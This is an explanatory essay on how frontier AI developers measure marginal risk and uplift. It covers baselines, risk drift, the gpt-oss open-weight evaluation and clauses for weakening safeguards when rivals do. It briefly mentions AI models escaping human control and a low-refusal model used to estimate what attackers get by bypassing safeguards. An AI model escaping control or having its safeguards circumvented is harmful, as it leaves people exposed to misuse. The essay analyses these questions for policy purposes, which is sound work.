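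Anthropic considered the crop exercise its strongest single sign of CB-2 abilities. Although every team had the model, the exercise is relevant to whether the model can replace a specialist. If generalists with the model do at least as well as specialists with it, they should also do at least as well as specialists without it, unless the model makes specialists worse. But there were only six teams, and if all were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places by chance one time in five.

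The teams in that exercise had 16 hours. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. No team attempted it without AI, so that figure is an expert guess at how long a control group would have taken.

Anthropic weighed this evidence against two main weaknesses. The model recombined published ideas well but rarely produced an original approach, and it had poor judgement about a project as a whole. It would notice a flaw in a plan and carry out the plan anyway, or overlook how small errors add up across many stages. The company also could not test in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work. Anthropic described the model as near the border and said its own judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

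The two conclusions are compatible. The model in the invented example likewise quadrupled a team's chances without replacing the specialist. But relying on CB-2 alone is a problem, because the threshold for novel weapons did not apply even though Anthropic thought the model could materially increase an expert team's chance of making one.

For both Fable 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's choice of safeguards followed the estimated uplift more closely than the threshold. Anthropic gave Fable 5 new classifiers that block requests for advanced biological research and pass them to a less capable model, and it planned to give vetted researchers access to the full abilities. In September, it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards on the public version.

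### Who decides what is significant

In a safety policy, "significant" uplift means uplift large enough to require action, whereas a statistically significant result is one that chance would rarely produce. A very large trial could find a statistically significant rise from 5.0% to 5.5% that no developer would act on, while a small one could miss a doubling that everyone would consider serious. Trial results therefore cannot show whether uplift is significant in the policy's sense until someone has decided how much uplift is too much.

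Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much uplift for novices is meaningful, and they offer their estimate as a starting point. If a developer had set the limit at double the baseline for a typical laboratory task, their interval of 0.74 to 2.62 would not establish whether the models had passed it. With a limit of five times the baseline, the same interval would indicate that they had not, at least for those participants and models.

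When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on the burden of proof. If a developer adds safeguards only after a trial demonstrates uplift, small trials make release easier because they seldom give conclusive results. They lead to more caution if the developer must rule out uplift before going without safeguards. Anthropic takes this second approach to CB-1, assuming that a model as capable as Mythos 5 has crossed the threshold unless there is compelling evidence that it has not. It did not apply that presumption to CB-2, where it weighed mixed evidence and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

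At both companies, most of the people who make these judgements are employees. Anthropic's specialists write up their findings and collect comments from colleagues, and its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. Anthropic also uses outside testers and aims to have independent reviewers examine its periodic Risk Reports. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". If a model sets off an alert but Google DeepMind considers the risk acceptable and the critical level distant, it may move the alert threshold. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the lower capability levels but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

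Developers also write the thresholds they interpret. Anthropic reworded CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it published its verdict on Mythos 5. ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' policy terms, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the new text clarified the earlier threshold's intended meaning. Even if so, a change of wording is most likely to change the verdict when a model is near the threshold. A numerical limit fixed before the trial would let outsiders check the verdict against the published results. It would still have to specify the task, the participants and what the control group may use.

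## What the model is compared with: baselines before and after AI

The tools available to the control group can affect the result of an uplift trial more than the model being tested does. Suppose 2% of novices succeed at a task with the ordinary internet, 20% succeed with the best AI model already on the market, and 22% succeed with a new one. The new model adds 20 percentage points if the control group has only the internet, but only 2 if the control group also has the older model.

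An uplift standard therefore also has the problem of alternative routes. A rival's equally good model raises b, the attacker's chance of success without the new model, until the uplift, w − b, is close to zero. The developer's choice of baseline, usually made before any testing, determines how much these alternatives count.

### Two kinds of baseline

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) names the two main baselines. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most "risk-enabling" models already available, meaning those that would help the attacker most. These may not be the best-known models or have the highest general scores.

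The term "pre-AI" is imprecise. A baseline that includes everything on the market in 2023 would include GPT-4, which came out that March, unless the developer excluded AI models separately.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, describe two other baselines that developers use. One is human performance, which shows how capable the model is but not what an attacker could do without it. The other is the company's own previous model, which leaves out any risk that model had already added. In 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* found it unclear whether a baseline with current AI should include the company's own systems or only those of its competitors. The choice matters most to the company with the strongest models, because the best alternative to its new model is often its own previous model.

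Researchers who model risk quantitatively have mostly used a baseline without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* starts from the risk without language models, which it estimates from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does the same for cybercrimes ranging from phishing to ransomware attacks on small firms. It compares the risk when criminals make no significant use of AI with the risk when they all use it fully. The difference measures what AI as a whole adds, so a developer can't use it to determine how much its own model contributes.

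Historical estimates also go out of date. If banks block more fraud than they did in 2021, a criminal with 2021 tools would do worse today than in 2021. A fair comparison combines the old tools with current defences, but nobody can observe that combination directly. An uplift trial comes closer because researchers can block AI tools for the control group, though they can't undo what participants have learned from chatbots.

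A pre-AI baseline adds little to an assessment of loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. This can't happen without AI, so the baseline b is zero and the whole risk is marginal.

### How small steps add up

Suppose an attacker succeeds 2% of the time without AI. Developers then release ten models in a row, each of which raises the attacker's chance of success by 2 percentage points over the best model already available. Every developer sets its threshold at a rise of 5 points.

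| Release | Chance of success with it | Gain over the best earlier option | Gain over the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2nd | 6% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3rd | 8% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 5th | 12% | 2 points | 10 points |
| 10th | 22% | 2 points | 20 points |

None of the ten models crosses the threshold with a post-AI baseline, although the attacker now succeeds eleven times as often. With a pre-AI baseline, the third model and every later one cross it. The success rate can rise this far without any model crossing the post-AI threshold even if nobody makes a mistake. If ten companies released one model each, all ten could truthfully report that they had added 2 points.

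The central worry in the 2025 paper on baselines is that each model can look safe when judged by the risk it adds, while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating.

The result also depends on how often companies release models. A company that saved up all ten improvements for a single release would add 20 points at once, four times the threshold, but the same improvements would pass if it released them one at a time. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it could deploy better models more often than ever before. More frequent releases make each step smaller even if progress is just as fast.

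A limit on the ratio is no safer. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could let risk grow exponentially. If each release makes an attacker 1.25 times as likely to succeed as the last, ten releases raise the chance of success from 2% to 18.6%. The increase per release grows from 0.5 percentage points to 3.7, but a developer that allows any model up to 1.5 times as helpful as the best existing one would approve all ten. The paper also singles out open-weight models, and rejects approving one by comparing it with the developer's previous open-weight release.

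The risk added at each step can also shrink, with equally odd results. A commenter on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* gives an example about superintelligent AI. The figures imply that each developer has an 80% chance of building it, and that disaster follows 90% of the time if anyone does. The chance of disaster is then 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. The third developer adds less than 3 percentage points, even though it does exactly what the first did. The post's author and the commenter agree that this calculation ignores the possibility of developers coordinating.

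Drift can happen only if each new model is allowed to add some risk. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Such a rule would have stopped the first of the ten models. It would also have stopped almost any general improvement, which may be why AI developers have preferred words such as "significant" and "meaningful" that permit some added risk.

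### When the past baseline is too old

A fixed past baseline has the opposite fault, because it eventually counts a model as dangerous even if removing it would change very little. Suppose that after the ten releases, another company publishes a model that gives the attacker an 8% chance of success. That is 6 points above the pre-AI baseline, so the model crosses the threshold. But the attacker can already get a 22% chance from the tenth model, so withholding the weaker one would prevent nothing. As models improve, nearly every useful one will cross a threshold set in 2021, and the threshold will no longer help a developer decide which models need the most care.

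This objection is strong if each company decides alone, but weaker if they all use the same fixed baseline. In the example, every company from the third onwards would then have to protect its model. If those protections worked, the attacker would still be at 6% after ten releases instead of 22%. Sharing a fixed baseline can therefore prevent the situation that makes such a baseline look pointless, as long as the other companies keep to it.

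A developer can also answer the objection by reporting both figures. If b(pre) is the chance of success without modern AI and b(post) is the chance with the best existing models, then:

w − b(pre) = [w − b(post)] + [b(post) − b(pre)]

The left-hand side is the gain over the pre-AI baseline. The first bracket on the right is what the new model adds to existing ones, and the second is what earlier AI models had already added. For the tenth release, 20 = 2 + 18. If extra tools never make an attacker less capable, the second bracket can't be negative, so the gain over existing models is never larger than the gain over the pre-AI baseline. That leaves three possible results.

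| Gain over the pre-AI baseline | Gain over existing models | What it means for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | The model gives little help, whatever else is available |
| Large | Large | The model creates most of the danger, and withholding it would prevent a lot |
| Large | Small | Earlier models created most of the danger, and withholding only this one would prevent little |

If a developer reports only the uplift over the post-AI baseline, a small figure could mean that AI has added little to what attackers can do, or that earlier models had already made them much more dangerous. If it reports only the uplift over the pre-AI baseline, readers can't tell whether a large figure comes from this model or from earlier ones, so they don't know whether withholding this model would help.

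The post-AI figure is also much harder to measure. Detecting the tenth model's 2-point gain, from 20% to 22%, would take about 6,500 people in each group by the usual formula for trial size, compared with about 40 for the 20-point gain over the pre-AI baseline.

The 2025 paper on baselines recommends that developers make clear which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The third recommendation is the most demanding because it requires someone to say how much total risk is too much, which capability thresholds do not specify.

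### What the developers wrote

The paper also reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent in which baseline they use. The wording of five companies' policies shows how much their baselines differ, and that one company can use several at once.

| Policy | What the model is compared with | Does that include other AI models? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High threshold for biology, 2025 | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | No recent ones |
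| OpenAI, High threshold for AI self-improvement, 2025 | The work of OpenAI's own researchers in 2024 | Yes, those they used in 2024 |
| Anthropic, first Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 | Existing means, but not other advanced AI | No |
| Anthropic, CB-1 threshold, July 2026 | The phrase "significantly help" leaves it open | Unclear |
| Meta, net-new criterion, 2026 | Existing tools and resources, but not general-purpose AI | No |
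| Meta, uplift studies, 2026 | Textbooks, the internet and existing AI models | Yes |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Current tools and information | Yes, open-weight models |
| Amazon, 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Unclear |

OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology is the clearest protection against drift, since no later release can change what existed then. Because the baseline assumes "unlimited access" to the tools of that year, evaluators don't have to argue about which ones a particular novice would have found. But OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity gives no date. One way a model can reach it is by removing "existing bottlenecks" to larger attacks. If a rival's model had already removed a bottleneck, a developer could argue that the bottleneck no longer existed for its own model to remove.

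Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, allowed the company to move a model to a less strict safety level if defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available. Anthropic did not count other companies' language models as part of that wider availability, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". The baseline could therefore include any change in the world except advances in AI. If someone published a textbook in 2025 that made an attack much easier, Anthropic's baseline would have included it, but OpenAI's 2021 baseline would not.

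The exception is hard to apply in borderline cases. If a user posts instructions written by a rival's model on a public website, those instructions are both the effect of a language model and information on the web. As AI systems write more of the internet, an internet baseline differs less from one that includes AI.

Anthropic later added a clause about rivals that release dangerous models without equivalent safeguards, but it covers what Anthropic does once a model is close to a threshold, not how it measures uplift. CB-1, Anthropic's current threshold for known weapons, doesn't specify what attackers would have without the model. The control group in Anthropic's 2026 chemistry exercise had only the internet, which gives some indication of the baseline, though that exercise concerned the higher CB-2 threshold.

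Meta uses different baselines at different stages of the same framework. Its net-new criterion and cyber scenarios exclude general-purpose or frontier AI from the baseline, but its uplift studies let the control group use existing AI models. In the example at the start of this section, Meta would count the threat as new, since only 2% of novices succeed without AI. But an uplift study as Meta defines it would find that the new model adds just 2 percentage points. Meta could therefore track a danger for years without an uplift study finding that any model added much to it.

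That outcome isn't inevitable, because Meta doesn't rely on uplift studies alone. For biology, it also compares models with human experts where it can. For the main cyber scenarios, it starts with a fixed threshold: a model stays at the Moderate level if it solves fewer than 75% of the simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge. This threshold doesn't change when a rival releases a better model, but it also doesn't measure how much a model adds to what attackers already have.

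### The debate over open-weight models

The concept of marginal risk is older than AI, and regulators use it for nuclear energy and transport. It became prominent in AI policy during a debate about whether developers should publish their models' weights, the parameters that determine how a model behaves. In 2023, a US executive order required the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of open-weight models.

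While the department was preparing its report, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that much of the research on misuse did not compare open models with existing tools. A study might show that an open model could help with a biological weapon or a scam without showing that it helped more than a web search. They found that past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk for most of the seven kinds of misuse they examined. They concluded that the research was insufficient to measure this risk. They did not conclude that the risk was low overall, though they thought it was low in some cases.

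Their definition allows the baseline to be either closed models, which stay on the developer's own systems, or pre-existing technologies, such as web search. Suppose an attacker succeeds 2% of the time with a search engine, 10% with a closed model, and 14% with an open version of the same model. Releasing the open version adds 4 percentage points over the closed model and 12 over web search. The 4-point figure is relevant to deciding how to release a model that will come out anyway, and the 12-point figure to deciding whether to release it at all.

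*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, summarises the method that Kapoor and colleagues proposed in six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without open models.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk of releasing the weights.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
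6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The second step compares a world that has open models with one that has none, so it measures their combined effect. If ten developers released open models that each added 2 points, this method would find an increase of 20 points, as long as analysts kept all ten out of the baseline. The drift appears when a developer assesses one release at a time and leaves every earlier open model in the baseline.

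The Department of Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report in July 2024. The NTIA also assessed marginal risks, comparing open-weight models with closed ones and with other technologies. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. That conclusion concerned the models of early 2024, which were far less capable than those that followed.

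### How OpenAI judged gpt-oss

OpenAI faced the same decision in August 2025, when it released its two gpt-oss models with open weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested what a skilled, well-funded attacker could get out of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They gave more weight to the comparison with existing technology than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because a developer can do little to correct a mistake after an open release.

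The open-weight comparison models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek's model, was included to estimate what an open model could do with web access. The closed comparison model was o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High level for both biology and cybersecurity.

| Test area | Compared with the open-weight models | Compared with o3 |
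|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | Generally the most capable, but clearly ahead of all three rivals on only one test | One point ahead on one test, behind on the others |
| Biology, outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek with web access | Similar on average |
| Cybersecurity | Not compared | Behind on every test, except where all models scored zero |

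The table gives the results for the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI modified to bring out its most dangerous abilities. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was possible. They also concluded that all the models they tested were well below High for cybersecurity. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

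The study contains two separate arguments. The first is that if o3 is below High and gpt-oss is generally no better than o3, then gpt-oss is probably below High. This argument concerns the model's own abilities, and for biology it uses a pre-AI baseline, because OpenAI defines High by comparison with the tools available in 2021. The second argument uses a post-AI baseline: rival open-weight models were nearly as good, so gpt-oss added little. Both comparisons were reassuring, but the second would have been much less so alone, because if the rival models had already made attackers very dangerous, those attackers would still be very dangerous even if gpt-oss added little.

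Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training and better tools but did not give them to the open-weight rivals, so they probably underestimated the rivals' worst case. If they had treated all the models equally, b would have been higher and the contribution of gpt-oss smaller.

The biology comparison also favoured the open model because Wallace and colleagues compared it with a version of o3 that rarely refuses, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could achieve by getting around o3's safeguards. A real attacker would have to get around them on OpenAI's servers, where the company can watch for misuse and close accounts. Equal scores therefore don't mean equal risk when one model is closed and the attacker can run the other on their own computer. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only test scores, and that models might also differ in how easy they are to run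 or adapt.

The baseline changed while the work was under way. SecureBio's tests do not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, because both were released after that analysis was complete.

Wallace and colleagues also advise developers of open-weight models to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, since a series of releases, each a small advance, could bring open models to High or Critical. Meta soon included their model, gpt-oss, in the baseline for judging Code World Model, which scored lower in biology and so did not raise the frontier. But the next open-weight model could score a few points above gpt-oss, and its developer could call the difference small.

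### How long a capability stays unique

Open-weight models are close behind the most capable closed models. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the gap at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated four to seven months on cyber tasks.

A verdict based on a post-AI baseline may therefore soon be out of date. Suppose a closed model released in January is the first to raise an attacker's chance of success, from 2% to 20%. Measured against existing models, it adds 18 points. If an open-weight model matches it in May, the same test in June would show the January model adding nothing, although neither that model nor the attacker has changed. A pre-AI baseline would give 18 points on both dates.

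The lag also limits the benefit of withholding a model, but doesn't eliminate it. If attackers make 100 attempts a month, withholding the January model prevents 18 successes a month until the open-weight model arrives, or 72 over four months and 126 over seven. A developer that says open models will catch up anyway is right about the following year, but overlooks the months before then, when defenders could be fixing the flaws that attackers would exploit.

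These estimates describe a typical gap, and a particular dangerous ability may spread faster or more slowly. But a developer with a four-month lead could lose half of it if testing takes two months before it publishes the result.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, may provide an early test. If the Institute's range holds for models this capable, open-weight models will match Astra's abilities between early January and early April 2027. From then on, a developer using a post-AI baseline could find that a new model with the same abilities adds almost nothing.

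## Whether a rival's release justifies weaker safeguards

If a new model adds almost nothing to what rivals already offer, its developer may ask whether it still needs its safeguards. Some frontier AI frameworks allow a developer to weaken its safeguards if a competitor has a comparable model with weaker ones. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published framework took competitors' models into account in some way.

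Companies in other industries seldom use a rival's conduct to justify weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### OpenAI's three conditions

OpenAI's clause, in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, is the most detailed. It applies if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

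- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI included the last condition to avoid a "race to the bottom", but it still lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards almost to a rival's level. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's block 30%. OpenAI could drop to 31% and remain more protective. Only its own judgement that this would meaningfully increase overall risk would prevent it, and OpenAI gives no figure for what counts as a meaningful increase. The conditions also don't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves.

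Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. That reading is fair, although the clause concerns safeguards rather than release. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a High or Critical model, so lowering that requirement could permit a release it would otherwise have to block.

A less prominent provision has no such conditions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A rival's careless release could therefore make the group more willing to accept modest safeguards from the start. Because this would not lower an existing requirement, OpenAI might not have to announce an adjustment or show that its safeguards were still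 more protective than the rival's. Either provision could change when OpenAI finishes rewriting the framework.

### How Anthropic reversed its starting point

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small in that case. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government for regulation. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay more protective than the rival.

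Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from a lower level and adopts stricter safeguards if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. For example, security that can stop a state from stealing a model's weights used to be a requirement for future models and is now a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards, and it promises to keep at least its AI Safety Level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do.

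Anthropic lists its commitments about competitors in an appendix. The table summarises them as they stood in version 3.4, from July 2026.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
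| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard, met only by models that could replace Anthropic's researchers and engineers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The commitments to delay don't cover a close race in which one rival has weak safeguards, the situation the old exception was for. They also don't apply if Anthropic is unsure what its rivals are doing, because each requires clear or strong evidence. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

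Anthropic has committed to disclosing its reasoning when it relies on arguments about rivals. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must approve it along with the chief executive. These rules make it harder to use the argument quietly, but they don't limit how much risk Anthropic may accept.

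A rival's release should not affect whether Anthropic's model crosses CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. In a footnote, Anthropic suggests judging the model against a world where the best AI models available are those of 2023. The rival's model matters only later, when Anthropic decides how to respond.

Williams and Freund came to view the new version fairly favourably, though they worry that it makes releasing a model with unacceptable risks more likely. They argue that the old exception gave Anthropic an incentive to call its added risk small even when it was not, and they prefer that the company be open about what it will do. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance, but he considers the change a broken promise that will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other and coordinate.

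### Other developers and the European code

GovAI's comparison covers four more companies. A rival's model can affect their decisions at different stages.

| Company | Version of its policy | What a rival's model can change |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | How strongly the company protects a model's weights from theft |
| Meta | February 2025 | The risk level, since a Critical model must "uniquely enable" a threat scenario |
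| Microsoft | February 2025 | Whether the model counts as having a dangerous capability, and at what level |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Possibly whether the model crosses a threshold, since "existing tools" may include other models |

In the passages that Williams and colleagues quote, none of the four sets conditions like OpenAI's. At Meta and Microsoft, the comparison can prevent a model from reaching the level that calls for stronger safeguards, so the company has no stronger safeguards to relax and no exception to announce. Meta has since made uniqueness less important, and its 2026 framework also counts models that contribute substantially.

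Google DeepMind may adjust its security if its model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This makes sense if anyone can download those models, because a thief would gain little by stealing an equivalent one. It makes less sense if the public can use them only through their developers' servers, because stolen weights would let a thief remove the kind of safeguards that those developers' customers still have to get around.

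The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes a narrower allowance. Commitment 6 exempts a model from the security requirements if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. Williams and colleagues read this as allowing providers to make that comparison for security, but find it less clear whether they may also do so for safety.

The Code allows a provider to do less testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have passed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. The provider must also know the reference model in detail and have no reason to doubt its safety. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, introduce no materially different risk scenario and have no known feature likely to increase the risk.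 This provision therefore does not let a provider do less testing because its model resembles a dangerous one.

### If we do not, someone else will

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the reasoning behind these clauses in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the work is bad but says that somebody else would do it anyway. For an AI developer, the argument needs four premises:

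1. Attackers can use the rival's model as easily and as effectively as ours.
2. The rival's model will stay available.
3. Our decision will not affect what other developers do.
4. A developer may drop a safeguard that prevents no harm.

Attackers who use one model won't necessarily switch to an equally capable rival. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, or may find it hard to switch, especially from an online service to a model they must run themselves. Suppose 1,000 people would attempt an attack, each with a 20% chance of success using either model without safeguards and a 2% chance using neither. If 600 of them know about the rival's unprotected model and can use it, and the developer's safeguards stop the other 400 from getting help, 128 attacks succeed on average. If the developer drops its safeguards, 200 succeed. The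 extra 72 come from people who would not have switched. An attacker may also do better with two unprotected models than with one if the models have different strengths.

Some harms don't involve a choice between models. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, it will harm more people as more people use it. Williams and colleagues also consider two models that each have a 1% chance of escaping human control. If the risks are independent, the combined chance is 1.99%, so the second model adds almost as much risk as it would alone. Biosecurity researchers sometimes treat the added risk as low when several laboratories already work with a virus, but Williams and colleagues note that those laboratories operate under strict regulation.

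Unless the rival has published its model's weights, it can still restrict the model later. By then, a developer that weakened its own safeguards to match may have published its own weights or given attackers weeks of unrestricted use.

The least plausible premise is that a release has no influence on other developers, because developers read each other's policies and test each other's models. Each release can help justify the next, as gpt-oss did when Meta judged Code World Model. Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the same transparency.

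A clause like OpenAI's can let one developer's weaker safeguards spread to others. Suppose ten developers have such a clause, and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping strong safeguards for a year if no rival weakens its own. The chance that at least one will weaken them is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the others could then claim grounds to follow. The collective-action objection is that every developer may prefer that all of them keep strong safeguards, but each is free to respond to the least careful among them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also warns that measuring risk against competitors could let companies weaken their standards together.

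Standards can also slip gradually, without any developer abandoning them outright, much as a moving baseline hides gradual increases in risk. If ten developers each raise the total risk by 1% a month, it grows by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year, even though each developer can truthfully say that it added only 1% each month. With only one such developer, the risk would grow by about 13% in a year.

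Critics of marginal risk add that perhaps three to ten developers build frontier models, so each one's equal share of the risk would not be tiny. If the total chance of a catastrophe were 10%, each of ten developers would account for 1%, which no other industry would regard as negligible.

**Dropping a safeguard that prevents nothing.** Glover took this premise seriously because he thought the consequences of an act matter. But he argued that people who rely on it often overlook indirect effects, such as encouraging others by their example. He also rejected the idea that a contribution too small to notice counts for nothing. In his best-known example, 100 bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but all 100 go hungry again.

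The example is a good answer to developers who each add a little risk. It is a weaker answer when two models are perfect substitutes, because removing just one of them then has no effect, not even one too small to notice.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made him worse off, given what the other did, but Parfit concludes that they harmed him together and both acted wrongly. He argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. To exclude bystanders, he counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. That group would include two developers with interchangeable unprotected models, but not the maker of a calculator the attacker used.

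The law sometimes reaches a similar result, which gives companies a practical reason for caution. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. No company could have prevented the disease by taking precautions on its own, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every company liable. A developer that introduced a safeguard and later removed it would also struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm.

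### What a developer must find out about its rival

A developer that accepts all four premises still has to show that they apply. Williams and colleagues break this into three steps: showing that the rival's model has crossed the threshold, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

Developers struggle to assess dangerous capabilities even in their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model required them. To assess a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test results that are incomplete, exaggerated or hard to compare with its own. A rival's safeguards are even harder to judge, because companies keep some of them secret and different techniques can give equal protection.

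Competitive pressure encourages a developer to overestimate a rival's capabilities and underestimate the rival's protections. Both errors make the developer's own safeguards seem less useful, which makes weakening them easier to justify. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts rigorously is therefore valuable, although OpenAI does not explain what would count as confirmation. Companies could also reduce the problem by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

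Williams and colleagues do not recommend banning the clauses. They accept marginal risk as a generally sensible measure but want more analysis and public debate before anyone treats comparison with competitors as good practice. They defer proposals for companies and governments to later briefs.

### The case against lone restraint

The best defence of the clauses is that one careful developer may greatly inconvenience its users while preventing very little harm. Suppose its filter wrongly refuses 1% of ten million legitimate biology questions a year, or 100,000 questions, many from students and researchers. If every attacker moves to a rival's unprotected model, the filter prevents no harm, and the staff who maintain it could be doing more useful safety work.

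Parfit's book offers some support for this defence too. He imagines four people who can save 100 trapped miners, and a fifth who is ready to replace any of the four. One of the four, acting alone, could instead save ten other people. Parfit thinks that person should save the ten, since the miners will survive either way. A developer could similarly argue that it should put its effort into work that nobody else can do.

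But what counts as "very little harm" depends on how severe the harm is. Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 5,000 people. Nine can switch to the rival's model, but the filter lowers the tenth group's chance of success from 20% to 2%. The filter then prevents an average of 0.18 attacks, or 900 deaths, a year, which most people would consider worth 100,000 refused questions. The defence works if almost every group would switch, and a developer would need evidence of that.

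Anthropic makes a different argument, about pausing. It fears that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a much better argument against a long pause than against a filter, since a company can run a filter and stay at the frontier. Anthropic has decided to keep its existing protections whatever its rivals do, which suggests that it considers the burden manageable.

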